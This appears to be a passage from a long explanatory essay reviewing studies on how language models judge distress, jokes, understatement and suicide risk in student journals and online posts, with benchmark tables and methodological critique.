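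The labelling rules in *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) put jokes, suspected sarcasm and suspected exaggeration in an "off-topic" category, along with any thought whose authenticity was unclear. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat doubtful cases as harmless. A school could create the same problem with a general-purpose model by adding "ignore jokes" to the prompt.

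*FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on recent models. It labels 1,049 memes about suicide for irony, metaphor and severity, with severity ranging from none, through a wish to be dead, to attempts and deaths. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model at rating severity, but it tended to rate the more severe memes too low. In a breakdown of 55 memes, apparently the ones it misrated, it rated 29 of the 48 ironic ones and 3 of the 7 non-ironic ones too low, though seven memes are too few for a firm comparison.

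Chen and colleagues report that this under-estimation persisted even when a model had correctly identified the figurative language. The best model at identifying it was a different one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result doesn't prove that a single model identified a joke and still under-estimated it. Claude's F1 of 87% on irony is also lower than the 90% a program would score by answering "ironic" every time, since 169 of the 208 test memes were ironic.

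### Whether to flag every joke

If models can't reliably separate harmless jokes from serious ones, a school might decide to flag them all. The argument for doing so is that an unnecessary check-in is awkward, whereas a missed warning could end in a death, and that humour doesn't show a student is safe.

But to flag every joke, a system must be able to recognize jokes. A keyword rule would catch "will kill me" and miss the five-year planner. *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (2024) makes a related point about word lists, noting that much of the language people use about death and suicide is metaphorical and depends on local context. General-purpose models should do better than a word list, but a model that calls half of all sincere posts sarcastic would flag a lot of writing that contains no joke.

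Chen and colleagues' results for three content moderation systems show that frequent flags don't guarantee that a system catches the serious cases. These are purpose-built systems, so their rates don't carry over to general-purpose models. The table gives the share of memes that each flagged for suicide or self-harm:

| Severity label | Azure | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 14% |
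| Wish to be dead | 27% | 31% | 24% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 62% | 39% | 48% |

Azure flagged memes with no suicidal content slightly more often than memes expressing a wish to be dead. All three systems also missed many of the memes about suicidal thoughts.

Dark humour often helps the person joking, too. *Sanity through Insanity*, on American veterans, describes research in which gallows humour helped people in difficult jobs to cope, partly because it was a private code among people with similar experiences. Students may have their own codes. If they learn that jokes lead to alerts, or hear that schools have punished students over them, some will stop joking in anything an adult might read. If a student mentions despair only in jokes, nobody would then be able to notice it.

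Because the flag is often wrong, the policy is reasonable only if the response is mild, such as a private question from an adult who knows the student. A better prompt would also let the model answer "unclear". In *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes*, models often chose a neutral category when they had one. "Unclear" would be the right answer for the student with the planner, and someone would then have to ask what the joke meant.

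## Understatement and distress that is not named

The invented journal entry ends, "Haven't really talked to anyone since Sunday but it's fine." The only emotional word in that sentence is "fine", so a program that adds up the emotional charge of words would probably rate it as mildly positive. A friend might worry, because several days without a real conversation is a long time for most students, and because the writer adds "but it's fine" when nobody has suggested otherwise. The writer seems to have noticed that the first half of the sentence sounds bad.

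Implicit distress is distress that a text conveys without naming it. A student might record a break-up in the same flat tone as a trip to the launderette. Another might stop mentioning the flatmates she used to write about every week. A student might also stop writing altogether, which can be a warning sign but leaves no text to read.

Most of these clues are visible only to a reader who knows how the student usually writes. Emotional words are easier to use because they're on the page, but they are an unreliable guide to how the writer feels. *The interplay between momentary experienced and verbally expressed negative affect within interactions* reports only inconsistent evidence that people express more negative emotion in words when they feel worse. In *Alexithymia in the Narratization of Romantic Relationships*, people who had trouble identifying their own feelings wrote about their relationships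 in fewer words, though negative emotion words still predominated.

Text can reveal more when people describe what is going through their minds. In *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025), language models estimated people's moods from such descriptions, and the estimates correlated with those people's questionnaire answers at 0.56 to 0.78. The researchers regard these figures as a likely upper limit for text that is less directly about inner states. A journal entry about a group project would presumably reveal less.

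A reader can also see too much in restraint. "It's fine" is often true, and the student may have spent four happy days at home with a novel. If a reader sees open distress in upset writing and hidden distress in calm writing, no entry could show that its writer is well.

### How common is understatement?

In *Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives*, Kim (2026) classed 20,223 posts from an online relationship forum, about 6% of those analysed, as "strategic understatement". This figure appears to indicate how common understatement is on the forum. Kim told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *A new study mapped 350,000 relationship stories and found a communication style*, that people often described painful experiences in "calm, restrained, or indirect language".

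The 6% figure doesn't measure that, however. Kim gave each post two scores from 0 to 10. The first, for complexity, rises with the variety of sentence lengths and with words and phrases such as "because" and "I realized". The second is meant to capture the intensity of the emotion that the words express, and it comes from VADER, a program that rates the emotional charge of a text by fixed rules. Kim (2026), in *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)*, gives the formula:

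intensity score = 5 × (c + 1)

Here *c* is VADER's overall rating, from -1 for the most negative wording to +1 for the most positive. A neutral post therefore scores 5, and a post full of despair scores near 0, as if it expressed almost no emotion.

Kim defines understatement as a high intensity score with low complexity. The average intensity score in that group was 9.96, so *c* was about 0.99. The category therefore seems to consist mostly of simple posts with very positive wording, and a long, complicated post about misery could end up under "strategic overstatement". This means the 6% can't be taken as the share of people who play down their distress. Kim shows how much such choices matter in a later essay on the same posts, *Robust to Which Measure?* (Kim, 2026), where the correlation between complexity and emotional intensity was -0.06 with one measure of intensity and 0.22 with another.

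Kim also had one model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 1,000 texts and scored them the same way. On a chart of the two scores, the human texts covered an area 1.70 times as large as the model's, measured by drawing the smallest outline without inward dents around each group. The problem with the intensity score affects this comparison too. But *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports a similar tendency in fiction. When people and models continued stories from *The New Yorker*, a classifier found emotion in 41% of the human sentences and 21% of the sentences by a fully trained model.

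Both results concern what models write. Kim told Dolan that models with a narrower range "may be less sensitive" to people who convey distress through understatement, silence or fragmented language, but this is a conjecture. Many people can recognise a restrained style that they couldn't write themselves, and a model that usually writes in warm, explicit sentences may still have learned from a lot of restrained prose. The only way to find out whether these models are less sensitive is to test how they read such texts.

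### Symptoms beside signs of coping

In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) tested five models on interviews with 555 adults about stressful experiences. The interviewers did not ask directly about symptoms. Separate structured diagnostic interviews with the same people supplied the reference labels. For each prompt, the model had to give a brief explanation and then a yes or no answer about one condition.

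The table shows the share of correct answers. The last row is for an imaginary program that says "no" to everyone.

| Model | Anxiety disorder | Depression | PTSD | Any disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
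| Always "no" | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The accuracy range of 0.49 to 0.86 is less impressive than it sounds. Only 81 of the 555 people had depression, so a program that answered "no" for everyone would score 0.85 while missing all of them. No model beat such a program on anxiety. The models still did better than chance on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for answering "no" for everyone. They scored between 0.16 and 0.38, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

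To learn why models missed diagnoses, Zhu and colleagues examined the explanations GPT-4.1 Mini wrote for people who had a diagnosis. They counted words about symptoms, disruption to daily life, and "protective context", their term for coping, social support and normal functioning.

For anxiety, the rationales in missed cases contained more symptom words than those in detected cases (4.2 against 3.5 on average) and more protective words (1.3 against 0.7). For PTSD, the rationales in missed cases also contained more symptom words (6.3 against 4.7), but the small difference in protective words could easily be due to chance. For depression, the clear difference was that rationales in missed cases mentioned disruption to daily life less often.

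Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model noticed the symptoms but discounted them because the person seemed to be managing. Someone can attend every lecture, see friends at the weekend and still have PTSD. If Zhu and colleagues are right, students who understate their distress are at particular risk of being missed, because by writing "it's fine" they are saying that they are managing.

Some discounting is reasonable, because people in the same data whose rationales contained more protective words were less likely to have a diagnosis. For depression, the standardised coefficient, a measure of the strength of association, was -0.48 for the diagnosis and -0.78 for the model's answer. The model was therefore right to treat coping as evidence against a diagnosis, but may have given it too much weight. The interviews also covered coping and support, so even people who were struggling had a chance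 to mention them.

The word-counting method also seems to have had no way to recognise denials. In a sample rationale that Zhu and colleagues print, the model writes that there are "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness" (anhedonia is a loss of pleasure). All three terms are on the list of symptom words. If many rationales were like this one, those for missed cases would contain extra symptom words simply because the model listed symptoms it had not found. The protective list has similar problems. For example, it includes "therapist", although a person who sees a therapist may well have a disorder.

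### Why a rationale is weak evidence

A more basic difficulty, which better counting would not remove, is that a model generates its rationale as it does any other text, and the rationale isn't a record of the calculations that produced the answer. Models learn what a sensible explanation looks like from a vast number of human ones, so they can produce one whether or not the points it mentions affected the answer. A rationale of two or three sentences must also leave out most of the interview.

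GPT-4.1 Mini wrote its rationale before its answer, so the wording of the rationale could have influenced the answer. Even if it did, readers could not tell from the rationale why the model mentioned a supportive wife and left out the nightmares.

A researcher could get stronger evidence by deleting only the passage about the wife and running the interview again. If the answer reliably changed from "no" to "yes" over many interviews, the model must have been using that passage. Zhu and colleagues did not try this, and they say their findings describe the model's output, not its internal reasoning. A school official who reads "shows good coping skills" next to an unflagged journal should be equally careful about assuming that this is why the model did not flag it.

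### Guarded and superficial answers

*Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) used texts that were even less like free writing. They came from the records of 1,064 psychiatric patients in Seoul, aged 18 to 39, who had completed 50 unfinished sentences about themselves, their families, gender and other people. Three models judged from the answers whether each patient was at high risk of depression. The researchers compared these judgments with scores on a depression questionnaire, where 810 patients (76%) were above the cutoff.

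The models did best with the sentences about the self, where their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.70 and 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen depressed patient a higher score than a randomly chosen non-depressed patient, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

These models could answer only 1 or 0, so ties were common. The depressed patient wins the comparison outright if the model is right about both people, and there is a tie if it gives both the same answer. Adding the first probability to half of the second gives:

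AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Together with the published accuracy, this gives a rough count of the patients GPT-4o got wrong. The counts in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

| GPT-4o, sentences about the self | No examples in prompt | Four examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 74% |
| Specificity | 54% | 77% |
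| Depressed patients missed (of 810) | 81 | 213 |
| Others flagged (of 254) | 117 | 58 |

The four examples slightly improved the model's AUROC but more than doubled the number of depressed patients it missed. A university that looked only at AUROC would not notice this. The table also shows that these models do not consistently miss distress. Without examples, GPT-4o flagged nearly half of the patients who were below the cutoff.

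Lho and colleagues examined two depressed patients whom GPT-4o missed. One was defensive and tried to present a positive self-image, and the other gave rather superficial answers. GPT-4o detected depression from a third patient's sentences about the self but not from that patient's sentences about gender, which showed no sign of it. A depressed student's reflective essay on a lab placement could also show no sign of depression because of its topic.

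Three cases can't show how often guardedness is the problem. The most guarded patients would also be hard to identify in this study, because the reference label came from the patients themselves. If a patient hid their depression in both the questionnaire and the sentences, the study would label them as not depressed and score a model that agreed as correct.

### Invented hints of suicidal thoughts

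Missing implicit distress matters most when the writer is thinking about suicide. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues built DeepSuiMind, a collection of 1,308 messages in which the speaker hints at suicidal thoughts without stating them. They sent the messages to eight models and had GPT-4 grade the replies.

A reply had to meet several conditions before GPT-4 could call it suitable, including acknowledging the person's feelings and encouraging them to seek support from other people. The researchers counted a reply as harmful if GPT-4 scored it below 60 out of 100. They then ran everything again with a warning that did not mention suicide but said the person had been "expressing existential concerns about purpose, belonging, and meaning".

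| Model | Suitable | Suitable, with warning | Harmful | Harmful, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.7% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 64.1% | 53.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 34.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 62.8% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.2% | 48.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.9% | 36.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% | 35.0% | 20.3% | 10.5% |
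| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.8% | 25.4% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

With the warning, seven of the eight models gave fewer harmful replies, but six of the eight also gave fewer suitable ones. Perhaps the mention of purpose and meaning led some models to discuss existence thoughtfully when the person needed a suggestion to talk to someone.

These percentages don't measure how often a model recognises suicidal thoughts. A model may recognise the danger but fail because it didn't recommend getting help, or it may pass without recognising anything because it recommends help to everybody. All 1,308 messages were meant to contain suicidal thoughts, so the test can't show how often a model would wrongly see them in a harmless message.

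The main objection is that a language model wrote the messages, under instructions to hint at a wish to disappear, keep the tone casual and avoid direct mention of death. Because no person wrote them, nobody can say what the "writer" felt. If models write with a narrower emotional range than people, as *Narrative Flattening* suggests for fiction, their hints may also resemble each other more than real ones do. The team kept a message only if two annotators both saw suicidal thoughts in it. That removed some bad examples, but it must also have removed any hint too faint for a human reader to notice, which is where a model's help would be most valuable.

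The researchers did take some of their scenarios from real Reddit posts that psychiatrists had labelled, and real messages with a confirmed label are scarce. Consistent with the other evidence, replies scored lower when a message didn't mention a specific problem, such as a lost job or a break-up, and higher when it contained openly distorted thinking, such as "I fail at everything I try." Models seem to do better when a text contains something explicit to respond to.

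### What newer models do when they can ask

All of the models in DeepSuiMind are old. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in simulated conversations of up to 20 turns with patients played by GPT-4o. Some of the 200 patients were at no risk, and others faced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. A patient might reveal a problem only indirectly, or mention a second one late in the conversation. GPT-4o also graded the models, using a scheme that matched the consensus of clinicians on 94.2% of items.

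The 125 versions tested, which included the same models with different prompts and settings, averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement. They averaged 79.9 for risk exploration, which means asking about the danger, how immediate it is and what might protect the person. Individual versions' scores for exploration ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. A higher reasoning setting lowered the combined score for judgement and exploration in 21 of 30 matched comparisons.

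Newer models are clearly much better at conversations of this kind than DeepSuiMind suggests. The scores are a less clear guide to how models read a journal, because the patients answered questions, so a vague remark in the second turn could become a plain statement by the tenth. A model reading a journal entry has only the vague remark, and some recent models tend to underestimate distress in that situation. The scores also combine direct and indirect disclosures, so the average may be high even if models do worse on the indirect ones.

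Vowels and colleagues also had clinicians rate how serious each patient's risk was. For suicide, two clinicians chose the same level of severity only 65.7% of the time. Across the four kinds of risk, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent. The clinicians had read the whole conversation, including the patient's answers to the model's questions.

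## Ordinary unhappiness read as serious distress

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat ordinary unhappiness as a clinical problem. *MHSafeEval* (2026) calls this overpathologizing and grades it by severity. In a milder case, a chatbot acting as a counsellor speculates that an everyday experience is "a core feature of certain personality disorders". In a worse one, it attributes many unrelated difficulties to a single hypothetical disorder. In the worst, it recommends a full psychiatric evaluation on limited evidence.

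A model that reads a journal can do something similar with one word, such as "severe". Aquilina, Li and Lin found in *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) that some models do this much more often than others.

### Insiders, outsiders and models

Aquilina and colleagues collected 1,198 posts from six Reddit communities, for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. None of them is mainly about mental health. The researchers then recruited 321 American adults, who made 9,587 judgments of how much distress the posts expressed.

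At least four insiders and four outsiders judged each post. Insiders shared the community's identity, so mothers judged posts from the mothers' forum. Insiders also knew which forum a post came from, and those who didn't already use it spent 5 to 10 minutes browsing it first. Outsiders didn't share the identity and saw only the post.

Everyone followed the same written rules. "None" meant that the writer expressed no negative feeling of their own, or only a fleeting or trivial one. "Mild" required a named negative feeling, with either no stated effect on daily life or some sign of coping or optimism. One example in the rules is a student who is "a bit anxious about finals" but expects to be fine after some sleep. "Moderate+" required explicit hopelessness, any thought of suicide or self-harm, or a negative feeling that interfered with sleep, work, study or relationships.

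The researchers combined each group's ratings into one label per post, giving less weight to inconsistent raters, and used the insiders' label as the reference. That label reflects what informed readers saw in a post, not the writer's own account or a diagnosis. Insiders' knowledge made only a small difference. On whether a post showed any distress, individual insiders agreed with the reference label 82.3% of the time and outsiders 80.5%. Because insiders had both the shared identity and the name of the forum, the study can't show which of the two helped.

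### Which way each model errs

The researchers tested three families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and three leading commercial models from 2025. The table gives the share of posts that each reader rated higher or lower than the insiders did. For the open-weight models, it uses the versions that write out their reasoning before answering.

| Reader | Too high | Too low | Too high, of posts with no or mild distress |
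|---|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders | 18% | 19% | 30% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 42% | 4% | 70% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 33% | 7% | 55% |
| Qwen3 30B | 23% | 15% | 38% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 18.6% | 19.6% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% | 16% |

A rating can be too high only for posts in which the insiders saw no distress or mild distress, about 60% of all posts. The last column is the first column divided by that share, so it is approximate.

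Open-weight models were right only 31% to 44% of the time on posts with no or mild distress. Their average accuracy was 85% on posts that insiders rated moderate or higher, but a model that rates nearly everything high will seldom miss a serious case. Unfamiliarity with the community can't fully explain why the models overrated distress, because the human outsiders knew the community no better and their errors were balanced between too high and too low.

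The version of a model matters as well as its family. A version of Qwen3 that doesn't reason before answering rated 42% of posts too high and 3% too low, almost the same as Olmo-3.

GPT-5's errors balanced out overall because it over-rated about half of the posts in which insiders saw no distress and under-rated 39% of those they rated moderate or higher. Aquilina and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that GPT-5 also inflates distress at the lower end. But the last column of the table suggests that human outsiders over-rated posts with no or mild distress about as often as GPT-5 did.

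Claude Opus 4 tended to under-rate distress instead. It over-rated only 21.5% of the posts without distress, but the published rates imply that it under-rated more than half of those with moderate or greater distress. All three commercial models still agreed with the insiders' label at least as well as a typical individual insider did, with F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the insider.

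More reasoning effort did not help GPT-5. At the high setting, it over-rated posts about as often as before, and the share of posts of moderate or higher severity that it under-rated rose from 39% to 47%. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) reports mixed results from asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before rating the severity of suicidal content. Its accuracy rose from 72.1% to 76.5% on single sentences but fell from 59% to 45% on long Reddit posts, which are usually more like journal entries.

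### Posts drawn at random

The way Aquilina and colleagues selected posts probably exaggerated the over-estimation. For each community, they used lists of emotional and mental health terms to find candidates, and Llama 3.3 70B sorted these by apparent distress and support-seeking. They took about 160 posts from this pool and another 40 at random from the whole forum. If models tend to over-read charged language, searching for it will turn up many posts that they over-read.

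The random posts provide a check. Insiders saw no distress in 52% of them, compared with 23% of the full set. A model therefore had more opportunities to over-rate these posts, yet every model did so less often:

| Model | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 7B | 38% | 5% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 25% | 11% |
| Qwen3 30B | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 14% |
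| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 30% |

Olmo-3 and Ministral-3 still leaned clearly upward. Qwen3's lean almost disappeared, since two percentage points amount to about five of the 237 posts. On posts with no or mild distress, the open-weight models' average accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. (The average of 44% doesn't quite fit the range of 31% to 44% that Aquilina and colleagues also report.)

A weekly journal is probably more like the random posts, because most weeks are uneventful. A school that used one of these models would therefore probably see less over-reading than in the main results. But even a model with 54% accuracy would misjudge nearly half of the entries by students who were fine or only a little unhappy.

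### Evidence from other and newer models

Earlier studies also found errors in both directions. Aquilina and colleagues cite 2025 work by Settanni and colleagues in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed well with clinicians about which posts were more urgent but tended to rate distress too high. In *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), models often diagnosed borderline personality disorder wrongly from people's accounts of their lives, while the GPT models tended to favour non-clinical labels. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment* (Xian, Ni and Wang, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 agreed poorly with a human evaluator about severity, particularly for mild depression.

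Later models still often miss the exact level. Krishnan and colleagues had a psychiatrist rate 516 posts from a forum about suicide on a four-level scale. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 each chose the psychiatrist's level for 52% of posts and came within one level for 88%. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on measures of choosing the exact level of suicide risk.

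A forum about suicide contains few posts about an ordinary bad week, so it's a poor place to look for over-reading. Krishnan and colleagues also used 405 sentences written by a clinician, including 180 happy, neutral, sad or angry ones that didn't mention suicide. GPT-5.5's ratings were off by an average of 0.22 levels across the whole set. Even if all its errors were on the 180 ordinary sentences, it rated at least half of them correctly. This is mildly reassuring about a much newer model, though a sentence that expresses one clear emotion is easier to read than a journal entry.

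Advice to seek help is a different measure, and some recent models gave it in response to very little sign of distress. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 840 statements written for the study about 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, ranging from no symptom to a severe one. All eight recommended professional help much more often for a mild symptom than for none, while further increases in severity often made less difference. All eight also recommended it in response to "My energy levels have not changed much."

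In a sample of model replies that a team member checked by hand, 23.5% suggested that the person might have a clinical condition. The rate was 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45.2% for Gemma 3 12B. About a quarter of the statements in the sample described no symptom.

A suggestion to see a doctor isn't a judgment that someone is severely distressed, and it may be sensible for a physical symptom such as a pounding heart. Six of the eight models recommended help less often when an earlier message showed the person coping reasonably well with events.

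### Charged phrases and inferred impairment

To look for possible causes of the over-estimates, Aquilina and colleagues examined rationales that Olmo-3 and Qwen3 had written about 37 posts. Like the rationales about missed diagnoses in the study by Zhu and colleagues, these may not show how a model reached its answer. But two patterns were common when a rating was too high.

One mistake was to fix on a charged phrase. A man with a high income and no family asked other men in his position how they felt, and wrote that he had "lost all hope". In its rationale, Qwen3 treated this as explicit hopelessness, which the rules list as a sign of moderate+ distress. But the post was short and described no effect on his daily life, and he seemed to be inviting other men to compare experiences.

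The other pattern was inferring that distress was disrupting someone's life when the text didn't say so. One poster described an "existential crisis" because partners had complained of not feeling needed. Insiders called this mild, but Qwen3 rated the post moderate+, and its rationale counted the complaint as damage to relationships.

Both patterns could affect the invented journal entry, where the student writes "Stats exam will kill me". A model that read the phrase as a suicidal thought would have to choose moderate+ under these rules. A model could also count the third all-nighter as disturbed sleep and the lack of conversation since Sunday as social withdrawal. But the student is presumably awake to revise, and doesn't write that low mood is keeping them from sleep or friends.

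The entry doesn't name a negative feeling either, so someone applying the rules strictly would choose "none". A friend worried about the silence since Sunday might say "mild". If a model also summed up the entry as "anxious", a word GPT-4o overused in EXPRESS, it would be adding a feeling the entry doesn't name.

Instructions can limit this kind of inference. In Lin's test of small open models on interviews, participants who had reported few or no symptoms of depression were a common source of false alarms. Even among the set-ups that ranked participants reasonably well, an average of 35% flagged each of these participants. Telling the models to rate only symptoms that participants explicitly reported, and to treat all others as absent, lowered the share of people they flagged by a median of 27 percentage points. But it also makes a student who only hints at distress easier to miss.

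Lin's models also flagged talkative participants more often than their questionnaire scores would predict. If the same is true of writing, models could flag students who write several pages a week more often than equally unhappy students who write two lines. Nobody has shown that this happens with writing, and some people may write more because they feel worse.

### Which communities the models misread most

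The open-weight models over-rated 40% to 42% of posts from the forums for non-binary people, women and veterans. They over-rated 27% of posts from the men's forum but under-rated 12% of them, a higher share than for any other group.

Disagreements between the human readers suggest one reason. Aquilina and colleagues describe a veteran who wrote vividly about how sudden fireworks affected him. Outsiders rated the post "moderate+", but insiders rated it "mild", apparently because they knew that many veterans react this way every July. A non-binary writer described constant shame and doubts about whether their identity was real. Insiders saw a familiar struggle with labels and chose "none", while outsiders again chose "moderate+".

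Inside knowledge can also raise a rating. A pregnant woman joked about her discomfort by comparing it to a scene in the film *Alien*. Outsiders saw no distress, but insiders from the mothers' forum rated the post moderate+. Some veterans among the insiders said they knew to look for unstated distress because veterans often hide their feelings.

The open-weight models resembled outsiders mainly in overestimating the distress in a post. Of the 210 posts that outsiders rated higher than insiders did, the models rated 64% to 89% too high. Of the 231 posts that outsiders rated lower, the models rated 13% to 41% too low. The models therefore repeated many of the outsiders' overestimates when problems were unfamiliar, but fewer of their underestimates when writers played down their distress.

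Insiders can be wrong, because a community can become so used to a problem that it stops treating it as one. A veteran who panics at every firework may be typical of the forum's members and still benefit from treatment.

### Telling the model who the writer is

The researchers tried to reduce these errors by giving the open-weight models the context that insiders had. They told the models to judge each post as a member of its community would, and in one version added example posts with the insiders' labels. With the examples, over-estimation fell in all six communities and total error fell in five, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

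However, the models underestimated distress more often than before. For the men's forum, overestimates fell from 27% to 24% but underestimates rose from 12% to 18%, so total errors increased. For the women's forum, underestimates rose from 8% to 17%.

For example, one veteran wrote about feeling guilty for receiving disability benefits and mentioned "icky thoughts" about self-harm. Qwen3 at first rated the post moderate+. With the examples in its prompt, it rated the post "none" with high confidence, and its rationale compared the post to a routine question about benefits.

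Insiders had labelled this post mild, so the researchers count the first answer as too high and the second as too low. But the first answer was right under the researchers' own rules, which rate any thought of self-harm as moderate or higher, so a closer match with a community's judgment is not always a safer reading.

A school could cause the same trade-off by telling a model that students exaggerate. The commercial models received no community prompts in this study, so they may respond differently to such context.

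### Race, dialect and language

Studies of race and dialect have found mixed results. The clearest evidence of over-reading concerns anger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) examined tweets from Los Angeles that contained many or few features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Three African American speakers of the dialect labeled the tweets with many of these features.

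GPT and BERT-based models wrongly labeled text as angry more than twice as often in the dialect as in general American English. For SpanEmo, a popular purpose-built emotion classifier, the false positive rate rose from 25% to 60%. The models' ratings, like those of annotators who didn't speak the dialect, depended more on features that involve profanity than the ratings of annotators who did. A stranger or a program could therefore mistake friendly or joking swearing in a diary for anger.

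Three annotators can't speak for everyone who uses the dialect, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014. But these three generally saw more emotion than the other annotators, which should have made false positives less likely. Mislabeling writing as angry is also different from mislabeling it as depressed, but it could lead school staff to see an unhappy student as a threat.

For depression, *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) found a different pattern. With one example in the prompt, a general-purpose model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.84 for African American participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for white participants. The score was always highest for African American participants, but the order of the other two groups changed with some prompts. These scores don't show whether the errors were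 mostly false positives or false negatives.

Equal accuracy would not guarantee equal treatment either. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) summarises a study in which Bouguettaya and colleagues tested four models on descriptions of psychiatric patients. The diagnoses mostly stayed the same when the description said the patient was African American, but the treatment recommendations often changed.

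Models' ratings can also depend on the language a text is written in. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 matching posts in English and Chinese. In both languages, the models tended to overrate the severity of posts with minimal or mild depression, but less so in Chinese. Underrating was more common in Chinese. GPT-4o underrated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. A bilingual student might therefore get a different reading depending on which language they write in.

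This doesn't show what happens when students write in a second language. A student with a limited English vocabulary might write "I am desperate" because they don't know a milder expression, and a model that focuses on charged phrases would over-rate the entry. Another might write only "I am sad" about something much worse, which the model could under-rate. A test for these errors would need the writers' own ratings, ideally in both languages.

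### The case for erring toward concern

The argument for flagging every joke also applies to over-estimation, since a missed case may be much worse than an unnecessary check-in. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a student is in serious distress, *M* is the harm of missing it and *F* is the harm of checking in on a student who is fine. Checking in is the better choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

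If *M* is 19 times as large as *F*, someone should check in whenever the probability is above 5%, even though most of the students they contacted at that level would be fine.

Benson and colleagues describe similar guidance for people without clinical training. These mental health first aid guidelines tell them to offer information about professional help even if the person they are helping seems hesitant. The mental health professionals in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) generally wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human care, although they recognised that a referral can feel like abandonment.

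There is even slight evidence that a cautious prompt can improve a model's ratings. When Krishnan and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash "when in doubt, classify higher", its accuracy rose from 51% to 53%. But all the posts came from the forum about suicide, where a suspicion of serious distress is more likely to be justified than in a class journal.

The argument supports checking in on students when the signs are weak, but it doesn't support inflating the rating. If the model exaggerates and the counsellor also acts on weak signs, the same risk is counted twice. Inflated ratings also make it harder to decide whom to see first, because mildly unhappy students get the same label as students in danger.

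Recognising a crisis also does not ensure a good response. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model had fully recognised a crisis, it still omitted at least one action that clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service, and a higher distress rating would not have corrected the omission.

The threshold also depends on how the institution responds. Krishnan and colleagues warn that an overreaction can lead to an unwarranted involuntary evaluation or take away a place where someone felt safe to talk, and that such experiences discourage people from seeking help later. If the response is harsh enough to make *F* a third of *M*, the threshold rises from 5% to 25%.

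## How a student's weekly journal becomes a referral

Researchers at Florida State University built CS-Guide, which reads computer science students' weekly journals. They published a simplified version of the prompt, the table of rules and a list of the model's mistakes, so a reader can follow a misread phrase through to the advice a student would receive.

The journals came from a scholarship programme for academically able students with financial need. The programme took in 54 students over four years, and they submitted about 7,000 journal entries and 13,000 grade entries. The people running it used these reports to decide how to help the students. The researchers later ran the system on a sample of the reports and compared its output with labels they had assigned by hand. They don't report using it with current students, and there seems to be no public record of anyone doing so since.

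### From a journal to a list of interventions

Each week, students reported their grades and wrote about their computer science courses, their other courses and any personal challenges. Ordinary code handled the grades by checking 13 conditions, such as a grade below B- in the week before the deadline for dropping a course, or three missed reports in a row.

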